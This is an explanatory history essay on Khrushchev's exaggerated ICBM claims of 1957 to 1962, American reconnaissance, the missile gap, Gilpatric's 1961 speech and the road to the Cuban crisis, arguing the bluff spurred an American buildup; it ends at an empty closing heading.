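# Khrushchev's missile bluff and the American buildup: when exaggerating strength provokes an arms race

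## Background: missiles, deterrence and the problem of counting what is hidden

Between 1957 and 1961 Soviet leaders claimed far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than they had. These rockets could carry a nuclear warhead between the Soviet Union and the United States. Many Americans came to fear a "missile gap", a Soviet lead in these weapons, and the United States went on to build a much larger missile force than the Soviet Union's. In February 1960 a National Intelligence Estimate, the agreed written judgment of the US intelligence agencies, projected that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961. In mid-1961 it had four launchers, according to a CIA history reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*.

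### What the missile changed

In the mid-1950s a nuclear attack would have come from bombers, which were slow. Soviet aircraft crossing the radar line in the far north of Canada would have needed about two hours to reach Maine and up to four to reach the Nebraska headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which ran the US Air Force's nuclear bombers. Fighters could attack the Soviet aircraft on the way, and Soviet commanders could call them back.

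An ICBM took less than 30 minutes to fly over the North Pole (Slantchev, 2014, *National Security Strategy*). U.S. missile-warning radar gave about fifteen minutes' notice, according to the National Security Archive. After launch, the defender could not stop the warhead and the attacker could not reliably recall it.

The loss of warning mattered most for the American bombers, which spent nearly all their time parked on large, fixed airfields. In 1956 RAND, a research institute that worked largely for the Air Force, concluded that a sensibly planned surprise attack could prevent the United States from mounting a sizable retaliatory strike. It expected Soviet ICBMs by 1960 or 1961. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, the RAND analyst Albert Wohlstetter (1958) compared the cost of a squadron of heavy bombers and its tankers, perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, with that of the single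 missile that might destroy it, perhaps $16 million. Even after allowing for missiles that failed or missed, he put the cost ratio at about ten to one in the attacker's favour.

Strategic Air Command responded by keeping part of its force loaded and crewed at the end of the runway, ready to leave within 15 minutes. According to the command's own history, *Peace . . . . is our Profession* (1991), this ground alert began in October 1957 with 11 per cent of the command's bombers and tankers. The share reached a third in 1960 and half in July 1961.

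### Deterrence and the second strike

Deterrence means keeping an opponent from acting by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. Because deterrence depends on what the opponent expects, a state with no missiles can deter an opponent that believes its rival has a hundred, for as long as the belief lasts.

Wohlstetter's article pointed out that a country's peacetime arsenal is a poor guide to the retaliation an attacker would face, because only the weapons that survive the attack can be used. Many commentators of the time had missed this. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. First-strike capability is the ability to destroy so much of an opponent's nuclear force that it cannot retaliate effectively.

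An invented example shows how the two are related. One country keeps 100 bombers at 20 airfields, five at each. Its opponent has missiles, each with an even chance of destroying the airfield it is aimed at. With 40 missiles, the opponent can aim two at each airfield. The chance that an airfield survives both is ½ × ½, or a quarter, so on average five airfields and 25 bombers remain. With 100 missiles, the opponent can aim five at each airfield, the chance of survival drops to 1 in 32, and about three bombers remain on average. The last column of the table gives the results if a third of the bombers are on alert and all of these take off in time.

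| Missiles in the attack | Bombers left, none on alert | Bombers left, a third on alert |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90 | 93 |
| 40 | 25 | 50 |
| 100 | 3 | 35 |

If the attacker could bear retaliation by three bombers but not by 25, then 100 missiles, but not 40, give it a first-strike capability against a force with no alert. The defender has the same aircraft at the same bases in every row, so whether it can deter an attack depends on the attacker's missile count, which it may have no way of seeing. Keeping bombers on alert makes that count matter less, which is a good reason to pay for an alert when the other side's forces are hidden.

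Wohlstetter took a more extreme case from the journalist Richard Rovere, who had written that even if the Russians had ten thousand warheads with a missile for each, and the Americans only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, aggression would still be folly. Wohlstetter replied that the chance of one of those bombers surviving on the ground would be about one in a million, even if the aircraft were dispersed and in strong shelters. A surviving bomber would then have to receive the order to go, reach Soviet territory with enough fuel, get past the air defences and destroy a target that might also be sheltered.

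A poorly protected strategic force is dangerous for both sides. RAND's *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, written in 1954, argued that a vulnerable American force would make both the United States and the Russians "trigger happy", the United States because it could do serious damage only by striking first. A well-protected force would remove the pressure on both sides to strike quickly.

RAND had in mind there a pre-emptive attack, which a state makes because it believes its opponent is about to strike. A state makes a preventive attack because it expects its opponent to be stronger later, even if the opponent has no plan to attack. The case for pre-emption depends on signs of what the opponent will do in the next hours or days, while the case for prevention depends on a forecast of the weapons it will have in some years' time.

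A government can boast of forces it already has ("we have a hundred missiles ready to fire") or of production ("our factories are turning them out"). When the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced in February 1959 that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs, he gave no number of missiles ready to fire. An opponent that believes a claim about existing forces must reckon with retaliation today. If it believes only the claim about production, it expects the balance to get worse but thinks it still has time to act, by building more weapons or by attacking first. The missile gap was largely a fear about production. Bird and Bird describe Americans comparing their own ICBM programme, as then planned, with estimates of a future Soviet force.

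### Looking into a closed country

The Soviet Union kept its forces well hidden. Stalin had reimposed severe peacetime security after the Second World War, and although Khrushchev relaxed some of it, most of the country remained closed to Western travellers. Soviet citizens who talked to foreigners risked the attention of the secret police. Bird and Bird write that for most of the 1950s, Western intelligence could not establish and keep a clandestine military source with access to the missile programmes. Much of the early information came from émigrés, who knew little about current work.

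American leaders saw this secrecy as a danger in itself. At a summit in July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed "open skies", under which each side could inspect the other from the air, but Moscow rejected the idea. In May 1960 Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, said in Senate testimony later released by the CIA that the Soviet Union was a "closed society" that hid its missiles, bombers and submarines as far as physically possible. In remarks that month, reproduced by Alpha History, Eisenhower spoke of a Soviet "fetish of secrecy and concealment" and said that in most of the world nobody could prepare a large attack in secret.

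American strength was much easier to assess. Wohlstetter used the published record of Senate hearings in 1956, which showed that American bombers flew an average of 31 hours a month, to calculate that about four per cent of them were in the air at any time. Anyone in Moscow could have done the same. The press also reported American test failures. Some of the openness was deliberate. In November 1957 General Thomas Power, who led Strategic Air Command, told the world's press about the bombers waiting on the runways because he thought the Soviets would be deterred only if they knew. The United States did keep important secrets, including its spy flights and, for a time, its ability to make a hydrogen bomb small enough for a missile. But the broad size and shape of its forces were public, while those of the Soviet Union's forces were private information, which one side has about its own strength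 and the other cannot see.

This kind of secrecy hides weakness as well as strength. An American analyst who found no missiles could conclude that none existed, or that he had looked in the wrong places. Bird and Bird call this the problem of proving a negative. A single photograph can confirm a launch site but can't rule out others elsewhere. If 20 sites were scattered at random and cameras had covered a tenth of the ground, the chance of having missed all 20 would be about one in eight, which is too high to rule out such a force. If the cameras had covered half the ground, the chance would be about one in a million.

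The first American tool for this search was the U-2, a reconnaissance plane that flew about fifteen miles up, beyond the reach of Soviet fighters. It first crossed the Soviet Union on 4 July 1956, and the CIA flew 24 such missions in all, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *U-2 Mission*. In August 1957, a U-2 searching along a railway line in Kazakhstan found the Soviet ICBM test range at Tyuratam. But each flight was risky and provocative, and Eisenhower stopped them for sixteen months at the height of the controversy.

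Accounts differ on how much the U-2 flights settled. The museum credits their photographs with helping to show that there was no missile gap. Bird and Bird say the U-2 photographed the test centres well but never covered most of the areas where the Soviets might have deployed missiles, which left the main question open. Their account fits the record better, since the agencies were still arguing over the size of the Soviet missile force a year after the last flight.

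Satellites provided coverage on the scale required. In February 1958 Eisenhower approved Corona, a satellite that dropped its exposed film back to earth in a capsule. Twelve missions failed before the first full success, launched on 18 August 1960. NRO's *CORONA*, a history from the US agency that runs spy satellites, reports that this mission photographed 1.65 million square miles of Soviet territory, about a fifth of the country, on more film than the whole U-2 programme had used until then. The early pictures had a ground resolution of only about 40 feet, but the first Soviet ICBM needed a massive launch installation. Over the following year, the satellites photographed suspected sites that turned out to be empty, unfinished or something else. Corona let the Americans check claims about Soviet strength without trusting the people who made them.

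### From the first test to Cuba

The Soviet Union announced its first successful ICBM test on 26 August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October. In November 1958 Khrushchev started a crisis over Berlin by demanding that American, British and French troops leave West Berlin within six months, but he let the deadline pass. The first American ICBM, an Atlas, went on alert on 31 October 1959. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 and captured its pilot, and Khrushchev walked out of that month's Paris summit, as the Eisenhower Library's *U-2 Spy Plane Incident* recounts. The Corona spy satellite programme recovered its first film in August. John F. Kennedy, who had campaigned on the missile gap, won the presidency in November, and in February 1961 his secretary of defense told reporters that if there was a gap it was in America's favour. That spring Oleg Penkovsky,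 a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that only a very small number of Soviet ICBMs were operational. Between June and September, as a second crisis over Berlin intensified, the US intelligence agencies drastically cut their estimate of the Soviet force. On 22 October 1962 Kennedy announced that Soviet missiles were in Cuba. By then Strategic Air Command had about 200 operational ICBMs, compared with 38 Soviet ICBM launchers in the middle of that year.

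For about four years, the Soviet Union claimed to be ahead of the United States in missiles when it was behind. Exaggerating its strength could help deter an attack, because an opponent that expects retaliation is less likely to strike. But the United States was much richer and, if alarmed, could outbuild the Soviet Union. It could also decide to attack while it still had the advantage. A weak state that wants time to catch up might do better to look weak, or at least to keep quiet. Why did Khrushchev overstate his country's strength instead, and how did this affect the Soviet Union?

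## What Soviet leaders claimed and what they had, 1955 to 1962

The exaggeration began with bombers. At the Aviation Day display in Moscow in July 1955, Western visitors saw what appeared to be 29 heavy bombers fly past the reviewing stand in three groups. In *Soviet Strategic Deception, 1955-1981*, Mihalka (1982) reports later estimates that the Soviet air force probably had only ten in working order. *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a CIA history, puts the apparent number at "at least 20" and says the same ten aircraft, probably every Bison jet bomber yet built, seem to have passed the stand more than once in different formations. From 20 bombers in the air, analysts could infer a total of up to 40, since an air force always has some aircraft under repair.

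Soviet leaders made little use of this success. Mihalka found no public claims, before or after the display, that Soviet strategic strength rested on bombers. When General Nathan Twining, the chief of staff of the US Air Force, visited in 1956, his hosts flew only seven heavy bombers. They took his party to an obsolescent aero-engine works and a factory for transport planes. One of the visitors asked why they had seen so few bombers. Marshal Zhukov, the defence minister, replied that the bombers were in production but that "we are a peaceful people" and did not want to boast about offensive weapons.

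Mihalka interprets the visit as an attempt to undo the impression left by the flyby, either because Moscow regretted it or because policy had changed once Khrushchev's faction was in control. That is plausible, although Zhukov still hinted in his answer that there were more bombers out of sight. American estimates of Soviet bomber production stayed too high until the end of 1957. The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons in total.

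### From a successful test to "enough"

In June 1956, more than a year before the first successful Soviet test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), Khrushchev told the visiting Shah of Iran that America itself was increasingly vulnerable to Soviet aircraft and missiles, and added, "We are not boasting." In *MAD, not Marx*, a study of Khrushchev's nuclear thinking based on Soviet archives, Craig and Radchenko (2018) comment that he was, of course, boasting.

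The Soviet Union's public ICBM claims began with a real test. In late August 1957 it announced that it had launched an ICBM and could now strike any place in the world. After Sputnik, in October, Khrushchev said "We now have all the rockets we need", including long-range ones. In November he told Henry Shapiro, United Press's Moscow correspondent, that Soviet ballistic missiles "cannot be stopped". Time reported that he invited American doubters to a peaceful rocket contest, like a rifle-shooting match. The Soviet Union would not have an ICBM in service for another two years. Khrushchev made similar claims to his allies, telling Mao Zedong in July 1958 that with the intercontinental missile "we also hold America by the throat".

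In November 1958, the month of his Berlin ultimatum, Khrushchev moved from claims about missile tests to claims about production. He told a Communist Party congress in February 1959 that the country had organised the serial production of ICBMs, and that this was "not just to hear ourselves talk". At the same congress, the new defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, thanked the people who had equipped the armed forces with ballistic missiles, including intercontinental ones. Malinovsky's remark went further because it implied that military units already had ICBMs, which they did not. Even then, Soviet speakers claimed only "no less force and capabilities" than the United States.

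By mid-1959, some Americans were saying that the Soviet Union had few ICBMs. Khrushchev answered that it was better to count the money in your own pocket than in the other fellow's, and that he had enough rockets for America too. In November he announced a stockpile so large that the Soviet Union, if attacked, would wipe out "all of our probable opponents". He repeated the threat in January 1960, when he announced a large cut in the army to the Supreme Soviet, the country's parliament. A Soviet statement soon afterwards said the country had "enough" rockets and mocked the CIA's Allen Dulles for trying to count them from Washington, which it said was as much use as "counting crows on the fence".

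Nobody could check Khrushchev's claim to have "enough" missiles against a count, and whether it was true depended on the target. The threat was credible against Turkey or Britain, because the Soviet Union was deploying shorter-range missiles that could reach them. The claim was false for the United States, and Khrushchev knew it. Craig and Radchenko found that he cited his General Staff's estimate that destroying the United States completely would take 300 ICBMs. He had none in service when he spoke in November 1959 and a single operational launch pad at Plesetsk, the first ICBM base, in January 1960. He did believe that far fewer than 300 would deter an attack, but that was not his public claim.

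Soviet leaders claimed to have enough before they claimed to be ahead. Mihalka dates the claims to be ahead from 1959, though the clearest one he quotes is from September 1960, when Khrushchev told the United Nations that his country was "superior in the most effective means of delivering nuclear weapons", by which he meant ICBMs. This was untrue. The United States never had fewer ICBMs deployed than the Soviet Union in these years, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. The September speech is also hard to reconcile with Mihalka's view that Khrushchev began to back away from such claims after the U-2 incident in May. Khrushchev did begin again to describe nuclear war as a catastrophe for both sides, and to praise his air defences, but he kept boasting about missiles.

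### The sausages

The most famous boast followed a few weeks later, though writers often cite it without its date. The Arms Control Association dates it only to "after the launch of Sputnik" and takes it from a later article. Craig and Radchenko mention it in passing while discussing 1959 and give no source.

On 11 October 1960, in a speech on disarmament, Khrushchev told the UN General Assembly that rocket production was now a matter of mass delivery, "like sausages that come out of an automatic machine". The best source for the remark, and for this translation, is *Time*'s *The Thunderer Departs*, a report from that month on the end of his stay in New York. It also quotes an unnamed senior delegate who repeated the comparison and said it had deeply impressed most of the delegates. The date comes from a film card in the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2019), which has Khrushchev speaking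 on disarmament that day, and from the history blog This Day in the '60s, which gives the same date for the remark.

There is good evidence that Khrushchev made the comparison, and of where he made it, but the English wording is a translation and versions differ. The remark explains less about the missile gap than its fame suggests. Khrushchev said "rockets" without giving a range, and he was describing an arms race that he said would end in war. He also made the remark three years after Americans had begun to worry about a gap, so it cannot have started that worry.

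### The missile behind the claims

Until the early 1960s the Soviet Union had only one type of ICBM, the R-7, which NATO called the SS-6. The R-7 made the successful test flight of August 1957, and a version of it put Sputnik into orbit. It was an excellent space launcher, and its descendants still carry spacecraft, but it was a poor weapon.

The R-7 burned kerosene with liquid oxygen, which boils away unless it is kept extremely cold, so crews could not keep a missile fuelled and waiting. Preparing one for launch took seven or eight hours at Plesetsk, in northern Russia, and 12 to 16 hours at the Tyuratam test range, according to the space-history site RussianSpaceWeb. The Federation of American Scientists gives a general figure of about ten hours. An American ICBM would have arrived in about half an hour, so a Soviet crew that started work at the first warning would have lost its missile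 hours before it was ready to launch.

The launch pads were large, fixed, unprotected against blast and expensive. NTI, a research organisation that works on nuclear threats, gives their cost as one reason the R-7 fell out of favour. The missile travelled to its pad by rail. When the CIA (1962) reviewed photographs of Soviet ICBM sites that October, it found that roads served all of them except the first-generation sites at Plesetsk. Once the Americans had found the pads, a few warheads could have destroyed the entire R-7 force. The force might have done terrible damage in a surprise attack, since each missile carried a warhead of three to five megatons, but its ability to retaliate after an American first strike depended on the pads staying hidden.

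The first version also had a range of about 8,000 kilometres, which limited the places from which it could reach the United States. The improved R-7A could fly farther, and seven of its eight test launches between December 1959 and July 1960 succeeded. But according to RussianSpaceWeb's account of the origins of Plesetsk, the missile's main operational base, no crew fired an R-7A from there until December 1965.

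Khrushchev cancelled most of the planned R-7 bases and waited for a second generation of missiles, according to the defence site Air Power Australia. He seems to have made the decision around 1958, although neither Air Power Australia nor Mihalka dates it. If so, he was announcing serial production at about the time he chose not to build the missile in large numbers.

Waiting for the new R-16 missile had drawbacks too. Builders began work on its first pads, at Plesetsk, only in August 1960. That October, about two weeks after the sausages speech, an R-16 exploded at the test range and killed Marshal Nedelin, the head of the rocket forces. The government announced that he had died in a plane crash, as The Space Review recounts. Secrecy had let Khrushchev claim missiles he did not have, and it also hid this failure.

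### How many there were

Published figures for the first Soviet ICBM force range from two to about a dozen. Most of the disagreement comes from the date chosen and whether the author counted missiles or launch pads.

A government commission declared the first Plesetsk pad operational in December 1959, and the first missile went on combat duty around the turn of the year. A second pad followed on 15 April 1960, which fits the Arms Control Association's figure of two ICBMs deployed by the end of 1960. Two more pads entered service on 15 July 1961, making four. The reference service Military Periscope also gives four as the total for the R-7's whole career. RussianSpaceWeb and Air Power Australia count six by including two pads at Tyuratam that were built for testing. The military-history site General Staff says only one of those two was equipped for combat duty, which would make the total five.

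Craig and Radchenko's figure of "just a dozen" at the start of 1960 refers to missiles. It need not contradict the other figures, because a base can store more missiles than it has pads. But spare missiles were of little use in the first hours of a war. A crew with one pad needed seven or eight hours to prepare each launch, so firing three missiles would have taken most of a day, even if the first launch did not damage the pad and nobody attacked it. The number of pads is therefore the better measure of the threat of a surprise attack.

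| Date | What Soviet leaders claimed | ICBM pads in service at Plesetsk |
|---|---|---|
| August 1957 | A successful test; any place in the world within reach | 0 |
| November 1958 to February 1959 | Serial production of ICBMs | 0 |
| November 1959 | Enough rockets to wipe out all probable opponents | 0 |
| January 1960 | The same claim repeated | 1 |
| September and October 1960 | Superiority in ICBMs; rockets "like sausages" | 2 |
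| July 1961 | Strength equal to the West's | 2, then 4 |
| January to May 1962 | Equal strength, or somewhat more | 4 for the R-7, with newer missiles entering service |

Even with both Tyuratam pads added to every row from 1960 onwards, the R-7 total never exceeds six, which is two per cent of the General Staff's figure of 300 missiles. The force reached 38 launchers by mid-1962 only with second-generation missiles.

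### Back to "equal"

Khrushchev retreated gradually. In July 1961, soon after meeting Kennedy in Vienna, he argued that "with equal strength, there must be equal rights" (quoted in Halpern 1964, *The Soviet Strategic Interest in Limited Disarmament*, a working paper by a CIA analyst). He was thus asking to be recognized as an equal some weeks before American officials began to claim clear superiority in public that September.

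After that, Khrushchev's ministers had few other arguments for Soviet strength. In January 1962 Malinovsky said that Kennedy had once admitted the two sides were equal. He called this "more or less correct" but insisted that the socialist camp was stronger. In May Khrushchev declared that Soviet strength was "not illusory". He too cited Kennedy on equality and said the Soviet side was ahead, but his reason was now that its forces included "all progressive and peace-loving peoples on earth", and he no longer cited missiles.

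When Soviet leaders claimed in 1959 to be no weaker than the United States, they were going further than they had before. By 1962 they had retreated to much the same claim, which was still an exaggeration. On 11 September 1962 the Soviet news agency TASS returned to the earlier boasting, stating that Soviet rockets were so powerful that the country had no need to look for sites abroad. The first shipload of missiles had reached Cuba three days earlier.

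### A deception made mostly of words

Mihalka wrote before the Soviet archives opened and had no Soviet plan for a missile deception, so he inferred one by comparing speeches with forces. He took most of his dated quotations from *Strategic Power and Soviet Foreign Policy*, a RAND study by Horelick and Rush (1965). He argued that a single boast may only show pride in a new weapon, but that years of boasting without the weapon to match suggest a policy. Some American writers objected in 1980 that Soviet leaders were only advertising their growing strategic forces in general, including the missiles aimed at Europe. Mihalka replied that the speeches had clearly stressed intercontinental range. He is right about the production claims of February 1959 and the claim of superiority in September 1960, though the objection has some force for Khrushchev's remark about producing missiles like sausages.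 The General Staff's figure of 300, which came to light later, makes it hard to believe that Khrushchev was honestly mistaken.

As far as anyone has found, the Soviet Union did not build dummy missiles. This is surprising, because Soviet military writing stressed the use of dummies, and they would have worked well against an opponent that relied on photographs. Ladislav Bittman, a former head of the Czechoslovak disinformation section, described a fuller deception effort. In 1963 the general staff set out to mislead NATO about the strength of the Czechoslovak army by planting distorted information in the press, feeding matching material to hundreds of double agents, building fake missile ramps and staging false troop transfers.

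Mihalka offers two explanations for the missing dummies. Soviet leaders may have thought that the Americans could not photograph deep inside the country, or their boasts may never have led to orders lower down. The first is hard to accept as it stands, since Moscow had protested about American spy flights as early as 1956, though it may not have known how good the cameras were. The second fits the Soviet conduct in Cuba, where crews did not camouflage the missile sites until after the Americans had found them.

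Khrushchev and Malinovsky also said that missiles, unlike bombers, needed no big airfields, and that it was easy to "completely conceal" their launch sites. Anyone who believed this would not take photographs showing no missiles as disproof of the boast. The claim about concealment was false for the R-7, which needed huge launch pads and a railway.

Bittman held that disinformation has to agree in part with what its target already knows. Here the true part was that the Soviet Union had tested an ICBM, put Sputnik into an orbit that passed over American cities, and, in January 1960, fired a long-range missile whose nose cone landed in the Pacific. A weaker country could not have faked these feats, because nobody can put a satellite into orbit without a very powerful rocket. But a launch shows only that a country can build such a rocket, not how many it has ready to fire. Khrushchev said only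 that there were "enough" and left the Americans to estimate the number.

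## The view that the bluff backfired

The Americans overestimated Soviet missile strength, and by the end of 1961 they were well ahead and still building. Several of the first people to study the episode concluded that Khrushchev had contributed to the American buildup. Halpern put this most bluntly, writing in a CIA working paper of March 1964 that the deception "had backfired". He argued that it had done "irreparable damage" to the Soviet Union by stimulating a major improvement in American defences and so widening the real American lead. The agency circulated the paper as an informal airing of the problem, and its conclusions were Halpern's alone.

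Halpern thought Khrushchev meant the boasts to win political concessions as well as to deter attack. He also thought Khrushchev wanted to hide from the West that the ICBM force planned for 1958 to 1962 would not close the gap and might even let it widen. If Halpern was right, Khrushchev's attempt to hide Soviet weakness made it worse.

In their 1965 RAND study, Horelick and Rush treated the boasts as a deliberate attempt to use strategic weapons for political gain, and compared what Soviet leaders threatened to do with what they could have done. They argued that the Soviets put missiles in Cuba because of the same weakness the boasts had hidden.

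Mihalka later argued, as a general rule, that it is not enough for a deception to work at the time if it provokes a reaction that later undoes the policy. He cites Nazi Germany as a government that understood this. In the late 1930s the Germans noticed that inflated figures for their forces in the British press were pushing Britain to rearm, so they spread the impression that German rearmament would only just keep pace with the current British programme. Khrushchev made no such correction after 1957, and Mihalka says his bragging brought him "an invigorated US armament program".

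The historian Tim Naftali, who has worked with Soviet records opened much later, takes a similar view. In the JFK Library panel discussion *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, he said Khrushchev did not understand that his bluffing encouraged the Americans to make the balance worse for him. Naftali added that Khrushchev probably believed he had no alternative. His support matters because the older verdicts are less independent than they look, since Mihalka relied heavily on Horelick and Rush, and because none of the earlier writers could see what Khrushchev said to his colleagues.

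### From boast to buildup

The full argument is a chain of causes that runs from 1957 to 1970.

| Step | What it asserts | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| From claim to fear | Soviet boasts made Americans expect a Soviet lead | American politics may have produced the fear |
| From fear to arming | The United States built more missiles than it otherwise would have | It may have wanted a force of that size anyway |
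| From arming to a real gap | The American lead grew because Moscow was not building to match | Very little, since the numbers are clear |
| From real gap to exposure | Washington learned that it was ahead and said so in public | It could have told Khrushchev privately |
| From exposure to Cuba | Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba to repair the balance cheaply | He may have been protecting Cuba |
| From Cuba to buildup | The defeat in Cuba led Moscow to pay for a huge ICBM force | Moscow may have been heading that way already |

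The bluff could have backfired even if the last two steps are wrong. If it caused an American buildup that outweighed the protection it gave, Khrushchev ended up worse off, and Cuba and the later buildup only added to his losses. But if the Americans would have built the same force anyway, the bluff did little harm, however strong the evidence about Cuba. The argument therefore depends mainly on the steps from claim to fear and from fear to arming, which later sections examine.

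These two steps seem plausible at first. Kahan and Long write in *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (1972) that Kennedy's officials took office genuinely believing the United States might soon be at a disadvantage. They promptly sped up the missile programmes, and when the gap proved to be a myth, they kept the increases as a "hedge" against future Soviet production.

Khrushchev might have foreseen this. The bomber scare of 1955 and 1956 had already led the Americans to buy more bombers. He may also have had a spy's help. John Prados, a historian on the JFK Library panel, pointed out that Soviet intelligence had recruited William Whalen, an American army officer on the staff of the Joint Chiefs who had access to the National Intelligence Estimates. Prados counted this as an advantage in planning the deception, but the estimates could equally have served as a warning, because anyone in Moscow who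 read them would have known how large a Soviet force the Americans were preparing to meet.

### Gilpatric's speech

On 21 October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, addressed the Business Council, a group of company executives, at Hot Springs, Virginia. Time printed long extracts in *Our Real Strength*. Gilpatric said that the United States had 600 heavy bombers able to reach the Soviet Union, many more medium bombers that could do so by refuelling in flight, and tens of thousands of vehicles of all ranges for delivering nuclear weapons. According to the military-history site Weapons and Warfare, he also listed six Polaris missile submarines and dozens of ICBMs.

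After the list, he made the more important claim that the United States could absorb a Soviet surprise attack and still strike back with at least as much destructive power as the Soviet Union could deliver by striking first.

Gilpatric gave no figure for Soviet missiles and did not explain how he knew. He said only that the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable" that Americans had to take the Kremlin's boasts at face value, as Realtime1960s' *Kennedy spokesman anyone who attacks U.S. will be destroyed* reports. Even without a figure, Khrushchev could infer that the Americans knew how few missiles he had, because an American official would hardly have made that comparison in public otherwise.

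Gilpatric's speech was government policy. Kennedy read it in advance. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, wrote parts of it, and the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, made changes. Gilpatric described this in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986*, a recording held by the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, and gave two reasons for speaking when he did.

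One reason was Berlin. East Germany had begun to build the Berlin Wall in August, Khrushchev was still threatening Western access to the city, and the administration wanted him to know that it would not back down. To explain the fear behind this, Kahan and Long cite Roger Hilsman, then the State Department's intelligence chief, who wrote that if Khrushchev went on thinking that the Americans believed in the missile gap, "he would very probably bring the world dangerously close to war". A bluffer who doesn't know that his opponent has seen through the bluff is dangerous because he keeps pressing demands, believing that his opponent is frightened.

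The other reason was that Washington was pressing its NATO allies to build up their non-nuclear forces so that it would have choices short of nuclear war. Gilpatric left for Europe straight afterwards, and he recalled that the speech made his talks with the British, Italian and West German defence ministers easier.

Elsewhere in his recollections, published by the Boston broadcaster WGBH, Gilpatric says that by February or March 1961 officials had concluded that the missile gap was in America's favour. He was speaking 25 years later and probably remembered more certainty than there was. Day points out in *Of myths and missiles* that satellites did not definitively rule out large ICBM deployments in unexplored Siberia until late 1961. Before then, a memorandum from early 1961, later published by the State Department, had recommended a public posture that avoided any hint of American inferiority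 "no matter what substantive facts the review may reveal".

Naftali finds it odd that nobody in the administration, so far as its records show, proposed telling Khrushchev privately that the Americans knew he was bluffing. The president and his brother Robert had a back channel to him. A private message would have corrected him without humiliating him before his allies and generals. But it would not have reassured NATO, and Khrushchev could have kept using the bluff on everybody else.

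### The Soviet reply

Two days after the speech, Marshal Malinovsky, the defence minister, told a Communist Party congress in Moscow that the United States was "preparing a surprise nuclear attack". He also said Soviet forces were ready to strike first if an aggressor was about to attack.

Halpern thought Soviet leaders had decided that a threat to strike first would be more believable than their old claim that they could retaliate after any attack. They were probably right, since the slow and exposed R-7 was of little use for retaliation. But a country whose forces are useful only in a first strike has a strong reason to attack early in a crisis, so the failure of the bluff made Soviet policy sound more dangerous.

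Halpern describes other Soviet measures as reactions to the collapse of the bluff, but they were under way or announced before Gilpatric's speech. Khrushchev halted his cut in the army and announced a larger military budget in July, and Soviet nuclear testing resumed on 1 September. On 30 October the Soviet Union exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest ever tested, but Khrushchev had announced it on 17 October, four days before the speech. Berlin and Kennedy's military increases that spring are likelier causes. The timing supports the claim that American arming provoked a Soviet response, but it is poor evidence that the speech did.

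In Naftali's view, the speech had its larger effect in 1962. He cites records of the Presidium, the Soviet leadership's inner council, in which Khrushchev told colleagues that the Americans would now play the "position of strength" game that Moscow had been playing. On Naftali's account, Khrushchev decided to deter the Americans by putting pressure on them around the world, rather than keep quiet, as might have been expected, while his new missiles came into service.

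### Missiles for Cuba

By 1962 Khrushchev needed more missiles that could reach the United States, and he needed them sooner than his factories could supply ICBMs. Kahan and Long explain that a crash programme did not appeal to him because building more of the existing, vulnerable ICBMs would have cost a great deal and added little security. The Soviet Union had plenty of shorter-range missiles, which it was already deploying against Western Europe and which could reach American cities from Cuba.

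The plan depended on secrecy. According to Mihalka, Khrushchev meant to announce the missiles during a visit to the United States after the congressional elections of November 1962. A historian interviewed by HistoryNet says Khrushchev intended to reveal them at the United Nations and then negotiate over Berlin, Laos and a ban on nuclear tests. Halpern believed that Soviet leaders expected an American blockade at worst, and that they thought they could withdraw without irretrievable political loss if Washington prepared to do more. Horelick's *The Cuban Missile Crisis* opens with Kennedy's remark that Khrushchev "obviously thought he could do it in secret".

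The deployment improved the Soviet Union's military position only modestly. Kahan and Long say that it doubled the number of warheads the Soviet Union could deliver to the United States by ballistic missile. Doubling a force of 38 ICBM launchers gives 76, while the Americans had about 200 ICBMs as well as submarines and bombers. RussianSpaceWeb's *Cuban missile crisis* concludes that even with the Cuban missiles the Soviet Union would have been far from parity. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, reportedly told colleagues that "a missile is a missile" wherever it stood, and Gilpatric said in WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that he had not regarded the move as a major strategic one.

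Kennedy cared more about how the missiles in Cuba would look. He said afterwards that they would have changed the balance of power politically, because "appearances contribute to reality". Khrushchev had relied on the same idea when he boasted about ICBMs. In Cuba he again tried to improve the apparent balance at low cost, but this time he used real weapons.

Khrushchev himself gave a different reason, saying he had sent the missiles to protect Cuba from invasion. Considerable evidence supports this. In April 1961 the United States had backed a failed landing by Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs. It then launched Operation Mongoose, a secret campaign against Fidel Castro's government, and plotted to kill Castro. The National Security Archive (2024) counts this harassment, along with Khrushchev's deceptive deployment, among the causes of the crisis. Pagliarini (2021), reviewing a history of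 the crisis by Serhii Plokhy, describes Khrushchev worrying on a trip to Bulgaria in 1962 about "losing" Cuba to a second, better organised invasion. When Khrushchev looked for a way out in October, he first asked for an American promise not to invade.

But the choice of weapon is hard to explain as a defense of Cuba. Soviet troops and short-range weapons, sent openly, would have deterred an invasion at much less risk. Defending the island did not require missiles that could hit Washington, and they could not deter anyone while they stayed secret. Khrushchev's request for a promise not to invade is also weak evidence, since by then he was looking for terms on which he could retreat and still claim success. RussianSpaceWeb calls it "extremely hard to believe" that Cuba's interests came before strategic calculation, though in its view Khrushchev convinced himself that they had.

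The two motives probably worked together. Pagliarini pairs the fear of losing Cuba with another worry of that spring, the successful test of the American Minuteman, an ICBM that did not need hours of fuelling. The threat to Cuba helps explain why Khrushchev acted there and why Castro accepted the missiles, while the strategic balance explains why Khrushchev sent that kind of missile. The backfire view depends only on the strategic motive, but it also assumes that the bluff caused the imbalance. That is only partly fair, because the United States would have had its large bomber force whatever Khrushchev said.

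### The buildup after Cuba

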